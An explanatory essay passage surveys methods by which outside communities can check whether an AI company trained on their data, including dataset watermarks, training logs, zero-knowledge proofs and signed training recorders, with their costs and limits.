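Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, spread such a signal across a dataset. They choose 250 random pairs of words as a secret key, and a language model lightly edits the texts so that the words in each pair appear together more often. The dataset's owner later asks the suspect model to write thousands of texts and checks whether the secret pairs appear together more often than other pairs.

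The researchers fine-tuned four language models on watermarked exam questions and detected the watermark in 58 of 60 runs. Their test would wrongly flag a model that wasn't trained on the watermarked text at most 5% of the time. The test also worked when watermarked text made up less than 5% of the fine-tuning data. They did not try it on a model's initial training, which involves far more text.

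Few of the communities described here could use this watermark. It requires a model that writes text, so it wouldn't work on a robotaxi or on a toxicity filter, which returns only a score. The owner also has to change the contributors' wording, and people who wrote statements about themselves at Pride might well object to that.

A company that wants to prove its honesty can also give outsiders evidence of what data it used. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any procedure by which a developer convinces a verifier of what data produced a model. The developer might save copies of the model during training and log the data used between one copy and the next. The verifier would then repeat parts of the training to check that the results match. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) suggested that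 a public trust could lend data to developers and require such logs in return.

A training log is only useful if the developer can't forge another that leads to the same model. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) points out that a successful forgery would make the model seem both to have been trained and not to have been trained on the same examples.

Repeating the training also means showing the verifier private data. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by using cryptography to convince someone that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposed such a proof for a limited form of fine-tuning. The proof would fail if the developer swapped in an unapproved example.

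Proving how a model was trained takes a lot of computation. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), training is substantially harder to prove than a single output. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a fairly small image model. At that speed, 10,000 steps would take more than three months.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) reduce the work of checking by attaching a recorder to the training run. At every step, the recorder adds fingerprints of the model and the data to a signed chain, and it repeats randomly selected steps to check them. A verifier can later ask whether the run included a particular example. Training a language model with two billion parameters took at most 19% longer than usual.

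This takes few enough resources to be practical, but the company has to install the recorder before training starts, and the faster version is secure only if the company can't tamper with it. The verifier also needs the finished model, which Waymo is unlikely to give to a school district, though an auditor inside the company might get it.

Random checks also protect small contributions poorly. If the recorder repeats 1% of the steps, a company that faked 300 steps would go undetected about 5% of the time. But 50 recordings of school buses might fit into a single step, and a company that faked only that step would go undetected 99% of the time. The community should therefore insist that the recorder repeat every step that supposedly contains its data.

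Liang and colleagues instead offer a way to prove how a finished model behaves. The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a code that ties it to one set of weights. The auditor then chooses the test, and the developer proves the model's score without revealing the weights. The developer can also prove that a new version does better than an old one, much as the school district would with its 40 secret scenes. The method is designed for language models and would need adapting for a car.

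Proving the main calculations on short texts took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers timed these calculations separately, so a complete proof could take longer. Leading commercial models are also probably far larger. The company would also need to prove that its product runs the model it committed to.

None of the companies described here seems to have offered an outside community a proof of either kind. Most communities would do better to ask for a signed statement of which version the company trained on their data, since it costs almost nothing and a company that lied could face legal trouble. But neither a statement nor a proof that the data was used in training would show that it changed the system's behaviour. A company could prove that it had trained on all 50 recordings, once each among millions of others, and still release a car that drives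 exactly as before.
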